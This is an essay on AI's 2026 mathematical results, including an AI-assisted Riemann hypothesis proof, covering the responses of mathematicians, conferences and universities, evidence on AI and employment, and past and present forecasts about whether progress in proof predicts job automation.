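
### The rest of a mathematician's job

Proving stated theorems is only one part of a mathematician's work, which also includes choosing problems, finding the right definitions, explaining results and teaching them. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", and not theorems by themselves.

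Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, considers a result in one of his unpublished papers his second best, although its proof takes only a few pages. The result was also easy to state once he had the right definitions. He says the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which to express it. Other mathematicians later built on this framework in a 700-page book. But his reputation came mainly from another paper, in which he used one of the same definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

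By his account, the profession gives no credit for definitions, looks down on explanation and awards the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems. Mathematicians were in effect using proof as a benchmark for one another, which worked fairly well because a person who proved a hard theorem had usually also understood the subject and chosen a worthwhile question. Braverman thinks that machines have broken this link, so mathematicians now have to decide openly what they value. He rejects the charge that this is moving the goalposts, since nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating if they lowered the price of gold as soon as someone discovered how to make it cheaply.

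Trying to prove something can also be worth more than the proof. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls attempting Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote out the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

$$\begin{array}{ccccccccc}0&&1&&8&&27&&64\\&1&&7&&19&&37&\\&&6&&12&&18&&\\&&&6&&6&&&\end{array}$$

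The last row is constant. He tried other powers and found that $n$th powers always end in a row of $n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ (here $3\times2\times1=6$). He learned a lot without proving the theorem, and a finished computer proof would not have given him the same experience.

The letter that Gowers declined to sign was a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026). The declaration gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week of publication on 11 September.

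After the Riemann proof appeared, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede gave a fuller version of the argument about understanding in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026). They point out that for most of history nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true, and others could then learn those ideas and use them elsewhere. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone, because they could in principle check it themselves. A formal proof that no person can read provides certainty but neither of these benefits.

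This describes what the first version of the Riemann proof lacked, but "empty" seems too strong, since people who only need to know whether the hypothesis is true now know. Mathematicians also relied on trust before this proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies to the Fields medallists by pointing out that the classification of finite simple groups, which human mathematicians proved, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks what counts as understanding has changed many times and will change again.

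### Whether AI can explain and choose too

Even if mathematicians' real product is understanding, AI may learn to supply that too. Häggström reports an argument by Fernando Borretti, who considered whether mathematicians might still direct AI towards promising problems, teach its results, study those results to give them meaning, or decide which ones join the standard body of knowledge. Borretti found no convincing reason why AI would not become better than people at these tasks too. He concedes that he may be wrong, but Häggström thinks he is probably right.

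AI already does some of the explaining. Gasarch (2026) observes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most of the papers OpenAI released in October were hard to read even for experts. His fellow blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one. Eight days after the Riemann proof appeared, Dunn (2026) published *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* for a general audience. Claude Fable 5.2 made its interactive pictures at his request.

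Explaining the proof to mathematicians is harder. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide for human readers, which grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The unfinished draft works through the simplest case in full but reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians still wanted to hear from a person. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

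The evidence on new concepts is less clear. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI's results so far were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, and that none had required an extensive new theory. It predicted that AI would develop such a theory too, probably sooner rather than later. The article predates the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

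### Who did what in the Riemann proof

According to the statement Alpöge released with the proof, he supplied the direction. As a student he had secretly planned to attempt the Riemann hypothesis decades later, so he tried to learn every tool that might help. He was working on how to combine two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simplified setting, and then found the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

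His example starts with an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in the 20th century for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The argument uses multiplicity, which is how many times over a function equals zero at the same point. For instance, $(x-1)^2$ has a double zero at 1, and differentiating it reveals this. But there is no obvious way to differentiate a number like 12. In place of differentiation, Alpöge and Claude used a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have $\sqrt X$ links to study the primes up to $X$, which means a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

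The Riemann hypothesis was proved quickly for such an old problem. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It starts with a result that OpenAI had released, and Alpöge praises the people there for their good taste in including it, so part of the direction came from outside his partnership with Claude.

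Alpöge did not fully understand the proof when he announced it. He says he has little expertise in one of the theories it depends on. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he paraphrased Claude's summary and warned that it might make no sense. He released only the Lean code because the full written version was too long and too badly written to be useful. He still plans to understand the argument, simplify it and explain it to others.

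This account comes from one participant, an employee of the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. It describes a person choosing the direction and a machine doing most of the technical work. It does not prove the person was necessary, because nobody has reported what the same model would have done alone after OpenAI's October release. An earlier attempt offers only weak evidence on this question. Claude was asked to resolve the hypothesis and failed, but it found a result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic published in August. Claude wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague then studied how it related to earlier work. Success in November may have depended on Alpöge's guidance, OpenAI's new result, a better model or all of these.

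### How conferences and universities responded

Theoretical computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the two most prestigious. Its committee explained in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably could not answer questions after a talk. A correct proof is no longer enough, because a conference is a place to meet as well as a way to select papers.

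The committee voted to try these rules for the 2027 meeting:

- An author may appear on at most five papers.
- All authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the work.
- The organisers post every submission publicly.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose it.

STOC's most unusual requirement is the video. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help prepare the slides, but an author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The call for papers also gives substantial weight to clear writing. A Lean check, by contrast, accepts any valid proof, however poorly its author understands it.

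Submissions rose despite the rules. The previous two meetings drew about 800 each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but STOC's public list has 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 for 800 papers. In practice, the committee sends many papers to outside reviewers. Proofs that are easier to produce have therefore created more work for the people who judge them, at least for now.

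*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, points out that the five-paper limit could hurt students whose adviser writes many papers. It adds that the video could put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage and might also let in unconscious bias.

Correspondence chess organisers couldn't keep machines out either, so they allowed them and kept the old way of choosing a winner, which soon stopped distinguishing between players. STOC also allowed machines, but added a test that it can still watch a person take. That test could also lose its value if authors learn to recite explanations that AI has written for them.

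Universities have the same problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends a statement by a group of theory professors, who want hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them, for example through a blackboard talk. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could do the testing, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to remain valuable, so that young researchers know what to work on.

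None of this has yet stopped universities from hiring. According to Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), demand for computer science graduates and enrolment both continued to fall, which should have reduced the need for professors. Yet quite a few departments were advertising several posts at once, perhaps because they were starting courses in AI. Many poorer universities were cutting back or had frozen hiring, but they also faced research funding cuts, stricter visa rules and a falling number of young people. These are impressions from one field, recorded only weeks after the largest results.

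### Software and less checkable work

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research of evidence up to mid-2026, found that employment in jobs that involve a lot of coding was still growing, though more slowly than before. Over the previous year, online advertisements for software developers had increased faster than those for other occupations. These findings are evidence against the idea that easy checking decides which workers AI replaces first, because programmers would then have suffered more than most.

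Greater productivity can lead to either more jobs or fewer. Suppose AI lets each programmer produce 25% more. If customers then want 40% more software because it is cheaper, companies need 12% more programmers ($1.40/1.25=1.12$). If customers want only 10% more, companies need 12% fewer. Whether a program can check the code affects how much AI raises output, but not how much more software customers will buy.

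Young workers have done worse. The unemployment rate for recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up from 4.0% three years earlier. Using records from a large payroll company, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among young software developers and customer service staff, while employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

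A program can check a developer's work much more easily than a customer service agent's. Tests can catch many faults in code, but it may take weeks to find out whether a customer was satisfied. The similar pattern in both jobs suggests that, if AI is the cause, workers' experience matters at least as much as how easily their work can be checked. Junior staff do more of the routine work that comes with clear instructions, and senior staff have more knowledge that nobody has written down.

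Experiments inside companies also found that AI helps the least experienced most. In a large call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less skilled staff, but the most skilled did not gain. In one programming study, people using a tool that suggests code finished tasks 56% faster, and another study found a benefit of 10% to 30%. These experiments used older models and measured how much AI helped a worker, so they cannot show how many workers an employer would still want.

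Whether advice can be checked quickly also affects who can safely use AI. When researchers gave an AI assistant to small-business owners in Kenya, the less skilled owners had lower revenue and profits than similar owners without it. They tended to follow generic advice that was wrong for their business, while better owners picked out the suggestions that suited them. A programmer who gets bad advice may see a test fail within seconds, but a shopkeeper may find out only at the end of the month, if at all.

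Work without an automatic check is also exposed to AI. Academic reviewers judge whether a paper's argument is sound and its findings matter, which no simple program can verify. Jones (2026), in *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”*, reports that two Harvard professors now consider AI's reviews better than the best human ones by every measure. One of them had set out to show the value of human reviewers. The professors had little to gain from the finding, which also cast doubt on the future of their own reviewing service.

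Businesses also use AI for work that a program can't check. SIEPR found that they used it most in sales and marketing, information technology, strategy, finance and accounting. Estimates of AI use vary widely. A representative Census Bureau survey found that about 20% of US firms used AI, while more than 40% of workers in a household survey said they used it in their jobs. Part of the difference arises because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. If one firm with 100 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of the firms use it, but that one firm employs 53% of the workers.

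### What employment figures cannot show

A small occupation could disappear completely with little effect on an overall unemployment rate of 4.0%. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, the rate would rise by about 0.005 percentage points if all 8,000 of Braverman's research mathematicians lost their jobs and found no others.

Researchers therefore compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. From 2022 to 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. This suggests that AI was not the main reason for the increase. But the comparison uses the 2021 exposure scores of Felten, Raj and Seamans, in which progress at strategy games counts as much as progress at language. In a review for Brookings, an economist notes that different measures of exposure rank occupations differently, and that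 measures of actual use produce yet another ranking. Several kinds of clerical work, for example, have high exposure and low use. Still, an earlier version of the unemployment comparison produced broadly the same result with other measures.

Causes other than AI may explain some of the fall in young workers' employment. The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and two studies found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those dates. Many companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work makes it harder to train beginners. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allowed for more of these influences, the fall in entry-level employment became notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a fall at that point, because models had improved and more firms were using them.

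Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI can be too high or too low. According to the Brookings review, a chief executive would rather give AI as the reason than admit to having hired too many people. Some companies also cut staff to free up money to spend on AI, which is an effect of AI but does not mean that a machine took over the work. The counts also miss jobs that disappear when a company stops replacing people who leave, because it doesn't announce a layoff. Personnel managers told researchers that AI's effects were easier to see in merged roles and in vacancies that companies chose not to fill.

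Employers have reported little change in employment from AI so far. Only 5% of firms in the Census survey reported any effect, and as many of those had gained staff as had lost them. A large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records found that AI changed how people spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings. Another study found that firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, although firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt it.

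These results are weak evidence of what the newest models can do. Businesses bought computers throughout the 1980s, but the economic returns became clear only in the late 1990s, after firms had retrained staff and reorganised their work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, draws on such delays to argue that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically. Most of the employment data also predate the strongest models. The graduate unemployment figure, for example, is from early 2026, before the sharp rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index.

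## Forecasts that reasoned from chess and proof to jobs

Employment figures measure AI's past effects on jobs, usually after a delay, so someone choosing a career needs forecasts. For almost seventy years, people have based such forecasts partly on chess and proof, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to test some of the reasoning.

### From a chess champion to every job

Herbert Simon, who doubted that ill-structured problems need a new kind of method, also made some of the first forecasts. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They had some grounds for confidence, because their program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding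 work of modern logic.

Deep Blue won its match 29 years after their deadline. The date of the first important theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they had planned the proof themselves. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that was about sixty years old but little known outside its field. The results of 2026 are clearly important, and they came 58 years after the deadline.

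Simon extended the forecast to jobs in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), where he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". His timetable put this about 17 years after a machine won the chess title. A machine beat the champion later than he predicted, and 29 years after that win, machines still cannot do every job.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had thought that a successful chess machine would reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had a similar view of chess but made the opposite forecast. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, because a program that could do so would have general intelligence and might turn down a game to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996,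 Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought". If he had been right in 1979, a program winning the chess title would have been excellent evidence that a machine could do most jobs.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that fits Deep Blue. Knuth was struck that AI could do almost everything that requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do "without thinking". In an online discussion of the book, the researcher Katja Grace raised the case of work that involves a lot of thinking but that nobody had tried much to automate, such as developing theories about the world or starting a successful company. She asked whether this work would be easy for machines, like chess, or hard, as seeing had been, once they could see and had common sense.

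Another participant replied that machines could not yet do mathematics or programming either, although neither needs much contact with the outside world. Knuth's remark was therefore premature. Mathematics and programming have since proved more like chess than like seeing. Grace's question about companies is still unanswered.

### Right about the feature, wrong about the reason

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They wrote that computers do relatively well when a problem can be specified, so that success is measurable and easy to evaluate. Their reason was that a programmer has to write rules for every contingency. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that neural networks soon made this reason obsolete, because they perform many tasks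 that nobody has reduced to rules. Easy evaluation still matters, mainly because it lets a model practise.

Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how many people would lose their jobs, so today's low unemployment does not refute their figure. But their reasoning would have been a poor guide to which tasks computers would learn next. It gave no reason to expect that models would learn to write essays before anyone could specify what makes an essay good.

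Erdil thinks this is a general weakness of extrapolation. Past trends are a good guide to tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but not to tasks that it cannot do at all. As an example, he reproduces AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which mentions neither mathematics nor programming.

For tasks beyond current systems, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which proves that they are possible. He supposes that researchers may need anywhere from $10^{30}$ to $10^{45}$ operations to discover learning methods as good as the brain's, with each power of ten equally likely. If they increase their total a thousandfold by 2030, they cover three of the fifteen powers, a chance of

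$$\frac{3}{45-30}=20\%$$

Erdil halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, then argues that the true figure is probably well above 10%. The estimate depends heavily on the upper limit, which nobody knows, and not on which tasks AI can do now.

### What the experts expected

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would reach many different milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives the wording of the tasks. One was to match the best entrants in the Putnam, the undergraduate mathematics contest. Another was to prove theorems good enough for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". The table shows roughly when respondents thought there would be a 50% chance that each milestone had been reached.

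| Milestone | Expected year | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working as a shop assistant | 2031 | Not reached |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | Reached |
| Routinely choosing and proving publishable theorems | 2059 | Partly reached |
| Doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | Not reached |
| Full automation of labour | 2138 | Not reached |

The experts expected AI to be able to serve customers in a shop nearly two decades before it could match the best students at the Putnam mathematics competition, but it matched the students first. AI has also proved many publishable theorems more than thirty years earlier than the experts expected, although people still choose most of the problems.

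The last two milestones are almost the same, because if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, employers could automate all labour. Yet their expected dates are 77 years apart, apparently because one question was about tasks and the other about occupations. The gap between mathematical research and broad automation is therefore either two years or 79, depending on which question is used. Adding these gaps to 2026 gives 2028 or 2105, so the survey is of little use for predicting when broad automation would follow mathematical research.

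A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A year earlier, the answer to the same question was 2060. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labour became 48 years earlier. ChatGPT was released in that interval, but forecasts that can move this far in a year are not very firm.

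The Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about a famous open problem. It asked its monthly panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, 2030 or 2040, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these problems. In August and September 2025, 277 experts took part in that round, according to the panel's report on it, LEAP (2025).

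The panel gave a 60% chance by 2040 and, as AIgazine reports, a 20% chance by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems, was resolved 14 months after the round closed, and Pagel lists a second among AI's results of 2026. A common penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$ for the 20% forecast. A 50% forecast would have a penalty of 0.25. One surprise does not show that the panel is unreliable, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

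The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the share when the forecast was made. It is too early to check this forecast, and assisting with an hour of work is much less than doing the job. The panel was cautious about both mathematics and work, but the early result in mathematics is not enough to show that the work forecast is also too low.

Other forecasters were at least as surprised. Mowshowitz found that the expected date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Some forecasters had probably not updated their answers. Claude itself estimated a 0.05% chance of a solution within a 40-day window, and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

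A related Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), remains unresolved, with a median forecast of December 2035. It resolves only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. Alpöge guided Claude, so the Riemann proof would fail the first condition.

A few people came much closer. Bessis (2026), in *Beyond the theorem economy*, recalls his April scenario, in which an AI company spends billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and produces a two-million-line Lean proof within a year. He was right about the problem and the form of the proof, though the first version of the actual proof was more than eight times as long as the one he described. In L Rudolf L's *A history of the future* (2025), an AI company solves a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026, with little immediate effect outside mathematics. This scenario is unusual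 because it has the right date but does not show AI taking over most jobs immediately afterward.

### A bet on the Olympiad

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy step by step before it overtook people at everything. Yudkowsky thought it might become very powerful with much less economic change beforehand. They wanted something they could test sooner, so in early 2022 they recorded forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

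In July 2025 Google's and OpenAI's models won gold, as Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?* recounts, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. He had given the outcome twice the probability. In information theory this advantage is worth one bit:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1$$

If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained only $\log_2(0.92/0.84)\approx0.13$ bits. He was always more likely to win the bet, but Yudkowsky stood to gain more.

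If the medal is a fair test, someone who began by trusting the two men equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by two to one. It is only a partial test, though, because both men thought gold unlikely and neither forecast linked a medal to a date for ordinary jobs. AI could jump ahead in mathematics and still improve gradually at office work.

### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett made a more precise forecast for Epoch AI in early 2025, giving about a 3 in 5 chance that AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. He meant that AI, given an arbitrary mathematical statement and 30 days, would find a correct proof or disproof more often than any individual mathematician would.

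Barnett reasoned that an AI can get feedback on a proof far more easily than on, say, a robot arm's attempt to load a dishwasher. Companies had only begun to use this advantage. By Erdil's estimate, DeepSeek had spent about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on the earlier stage of training. Barnett expected a leap like the one before AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, when a rapid increase in computing power surprised most forecasters.

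He expected most paid work to lag behind mathematics because it lacks two things that mathematics has, which are training text that contains most of what the task requires and a cheap way to check solutions. Video editing lacks both. Anyone can find instructions for the software online, but few people have written down how to judge whether a cut works, and getting an expert's opinion on every cut is slow and expensive.

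Barnett's faster group also included some tasks without exact answers. If another language model can reliably identify good work, checking still takes little effort, so he thought AI might also improve greatly at legal writing and financial modelling. But he expected that AI would need further breakthroughs, including better long-term memory and robotics, before it could replace workers across the economy.

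The mathematical forecast has another year to run. AI has already proved theorems that defeated the best mathematicians, but nobody has carried out the comparison that Barnett described. It requires arbitrary statements, whereas companies mostly publish the problems their models solved and leave out the failures. The Riemann proof would not qualify, because a person guided it and Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, more than a month. Even so, AI may well have met the standard already, because any one mathematician knows only a small part of mathematics and would fail on most arbitrary statements within a month.

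The lag Barnett predicted has also appeared. In July 2026, AI was already producing new mathematics, but the best system still failed on about five in six freelance projects. Barnett did not say how long the lag would last, so his forecast can be judged only on the order of events, which he has had right so far.

### Hilton's forecast and Greenblatt's reply

After the Olympiad results of 2025, the AI safety researcher Jacob Hilton wrote in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that for several years around 2030, AI might be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics but worse than people at most office jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he meant that AI could solve within a couple of hours any problem that a human mathematician could have solved in about ten years.

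Hilton argued for early success in mathematics on grounds similar to Barnett's, but also identified what was still missing. A system that has passed human level cannot rely on human solutions to check its work. It needs a steady supply of new problems, varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and graded finely enough to learn from. It also needs a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. Hilton thought both were achievable without enormous expense, and allowed four to eight years.

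He was sceptical that AI would automate more than a few per cent of the economy by 2033, for three reasons:

- AI had improved more slowly at tasks that are hard to check, such as managing a small business, than at mathematics.
- Companies might have to collect expensive feedback from the real world over long periods. Building the means to do so could add a lag of two to five years or more.
- AI companies' revenue was only about 0.01% of world output. OpenAI projected that its own would grow tenfold in four years. Repeating that growth for another four years gives $0.01\%\times10\times10=1\%$ by 2033.

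The last reason has already weakened. Tenfold growth in four years means multiplying revenue by about 1.8 a year. Wiblin said in a July podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew in the first half of 2026 at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. Anthropic's growth then slowed to about 47% a quarter, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), but even that rate would multiply its revenue by $1.47^4\approx4.7$ in a year. Customers may be paying for help with their work rather than for automation, so Hilton's conclusion, which can't be scored before 2033, could still be right.

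Hilton's mathematical forecast may come true early. OpenAI's October results took the equivalent of about three hours' thinking on average, which is close to the couple of hours in his forecast. But this average covers only the problems the model solved, while Hilton's definition covers every problem within a mathematician's reach.

Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that this exclusion might account for much of Hilton's conclusion. AI that was superhuman at every task that is cheap and easy to check could do a lot of coding and some small research tasks. Greenblatt guessed that fully automating research engineering, the work of building and running experiments, might make AI progress three times as fast. If broad automation would otherwise come six years after mathematics, it would then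 come two years after.

Greenblatt agreed with Hilton that AI could plausibly be far ahead in formal fields for several years, and noted that automating research engineering would also require skill at some informal tasks. Hilton expected easily checked software work to stay close to mathematics, but most of the economy to lag. They disagreed mainly about how much AI research resembles mathematics.

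The same discussion raised another way the lag could shrink. Some industries build and test prototypes because hiring a mathematician would take too long. If proof became almost free, engineers might redesign the work to rely on proof instead. One commenter imagined dozens of designs a day for $1,000, where each had taken six months and $50,000, but could not name an industry where this would happen. Hilton also expected businesses to adapt their tasks to AI, though perhaps more slowly than AI learned the original tasks.

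### The dispute after the Riemann proof

Munchau (2026) makes the boldest inference in his title, *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*. He was less worried about mathematicians, who could still interpret proofs and ask interesting questions, than about everyone else. He quoted a 2024 remark by the number theorist Andrew Sutherland that if AI ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of people's worries.

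The title follows only if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines. Chess engines that cannot add up a bill are counterexamples, as are general models that can do research mathematics but cannot redraw a ring to a professional standard. Munchau himself mentions that radiologists still have jobs, despite AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's famous prediction. Correlations between benchmarks support the more modest premise that the general progress behind the proof is also improving AI's office work. They suggest continued improvement, but not that any particular job is now within reach.

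In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium is not yet fit for a weapon, but the same process may soon produce uranium that is.

Yudkowsky also addresses the objection that AI's successes before November might have come from famous problems that happened to suit it. People had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could say that they had chosen the test after seeing the result. This is a good reason to take the proof seriously as evidence about mathematics, but it does not make the hypothesis a better test of anything else.

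Yudkowsky's argument about ordinary jobs depends on two premises. The first is that AI research is testable enough for the training used on mathematics to work there too. The second is that better AI research will then produce systems that can do work that is hard to test. The argument therefore doesn't require most jobs to resemble proof. A system trained on mathematics might learn nothing about cafés but help build a successor that could run one and outcompete a human owner.

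The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus resists both inferences in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026). He calls the result amazing but compares it to Deep Blue's victory, which many people expected to change the world. He stresses that Alpöge guided the work, and that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. In 2024 he predicted that methods based on exact checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

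His argument works only if AI's mathematical ability depends on resources that other fields lack. The unit distance result of May 2026 is evidence against a strong version of that premise. According to Wiblin, an ordinary language model found the result by reasoning in text, without mathematical software or special training in mathematics. The comparison with Deep Blue is also imperfect, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while versions of Claude write software and office documents.

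Marcus adds that Anthropic's share price barely moved in after-hours trading. This is weak evidence, because investors may already have expected such progress, and a share price reflects one company's profits rather than what AI can do. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts Marcus among the commentators whom the announcement surprised. This counts against his forecasts about mathematics, but he could still be right about business.

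Some forecasters then overcorrected. Within a week, bettors on prediction markets raised their estimate of the chance that the P versus NP problem would be solved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but considered the jump an overreaction, especially the 16% chance that bettors gave to a verified solution within 37 days.

### Messy work and faster AI research

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had already decided in July to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to follow its progress on messy work instead. He considers the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the main uncertainties about when AI will match people generally. AI was getting better at both, but he knew of no way to measure whether the gap was growing or shrinking. METR had found similar rates of improvement on cleaner and messier tasks,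 but all the tasks it tested were much tidier than running a business.

His own evidence came partly from the café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm under an AI manager. In two months its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, and the manager once ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. Wiblin pointed out that many cafés opened by people also fail. He would change his mind considerably if AI-run businesses began to compete with human-run ones, because running a business requires doing whole jobs, not just separate tasks.

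Wiblin's reaction to the unit distance result is a useful check on his method. He was unsure whether the result should affect his forecast, partly because OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried. He said that a mathematical renaissance he had once expected had not arrived, "at least not yet". Three months later, OpenAI released hundreds of results. He had also said that big flashes of insight would impress him more than methodical work, because training does not directly reward such flashes. Alpöge's account of how Claude suggested the length of a chain of operations may describe a flash of this kind, but it is one participant's impression.

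The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast sharply in November without relying on mathematics. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved one member's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little, but it began to look beyond METR's time horizons because nobody knew what task length would correspond to a fully automated coder.

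On 10 November, ten days before the Riemann proof appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Once it arrived, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Previously, even the most bullish of the forecasters had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

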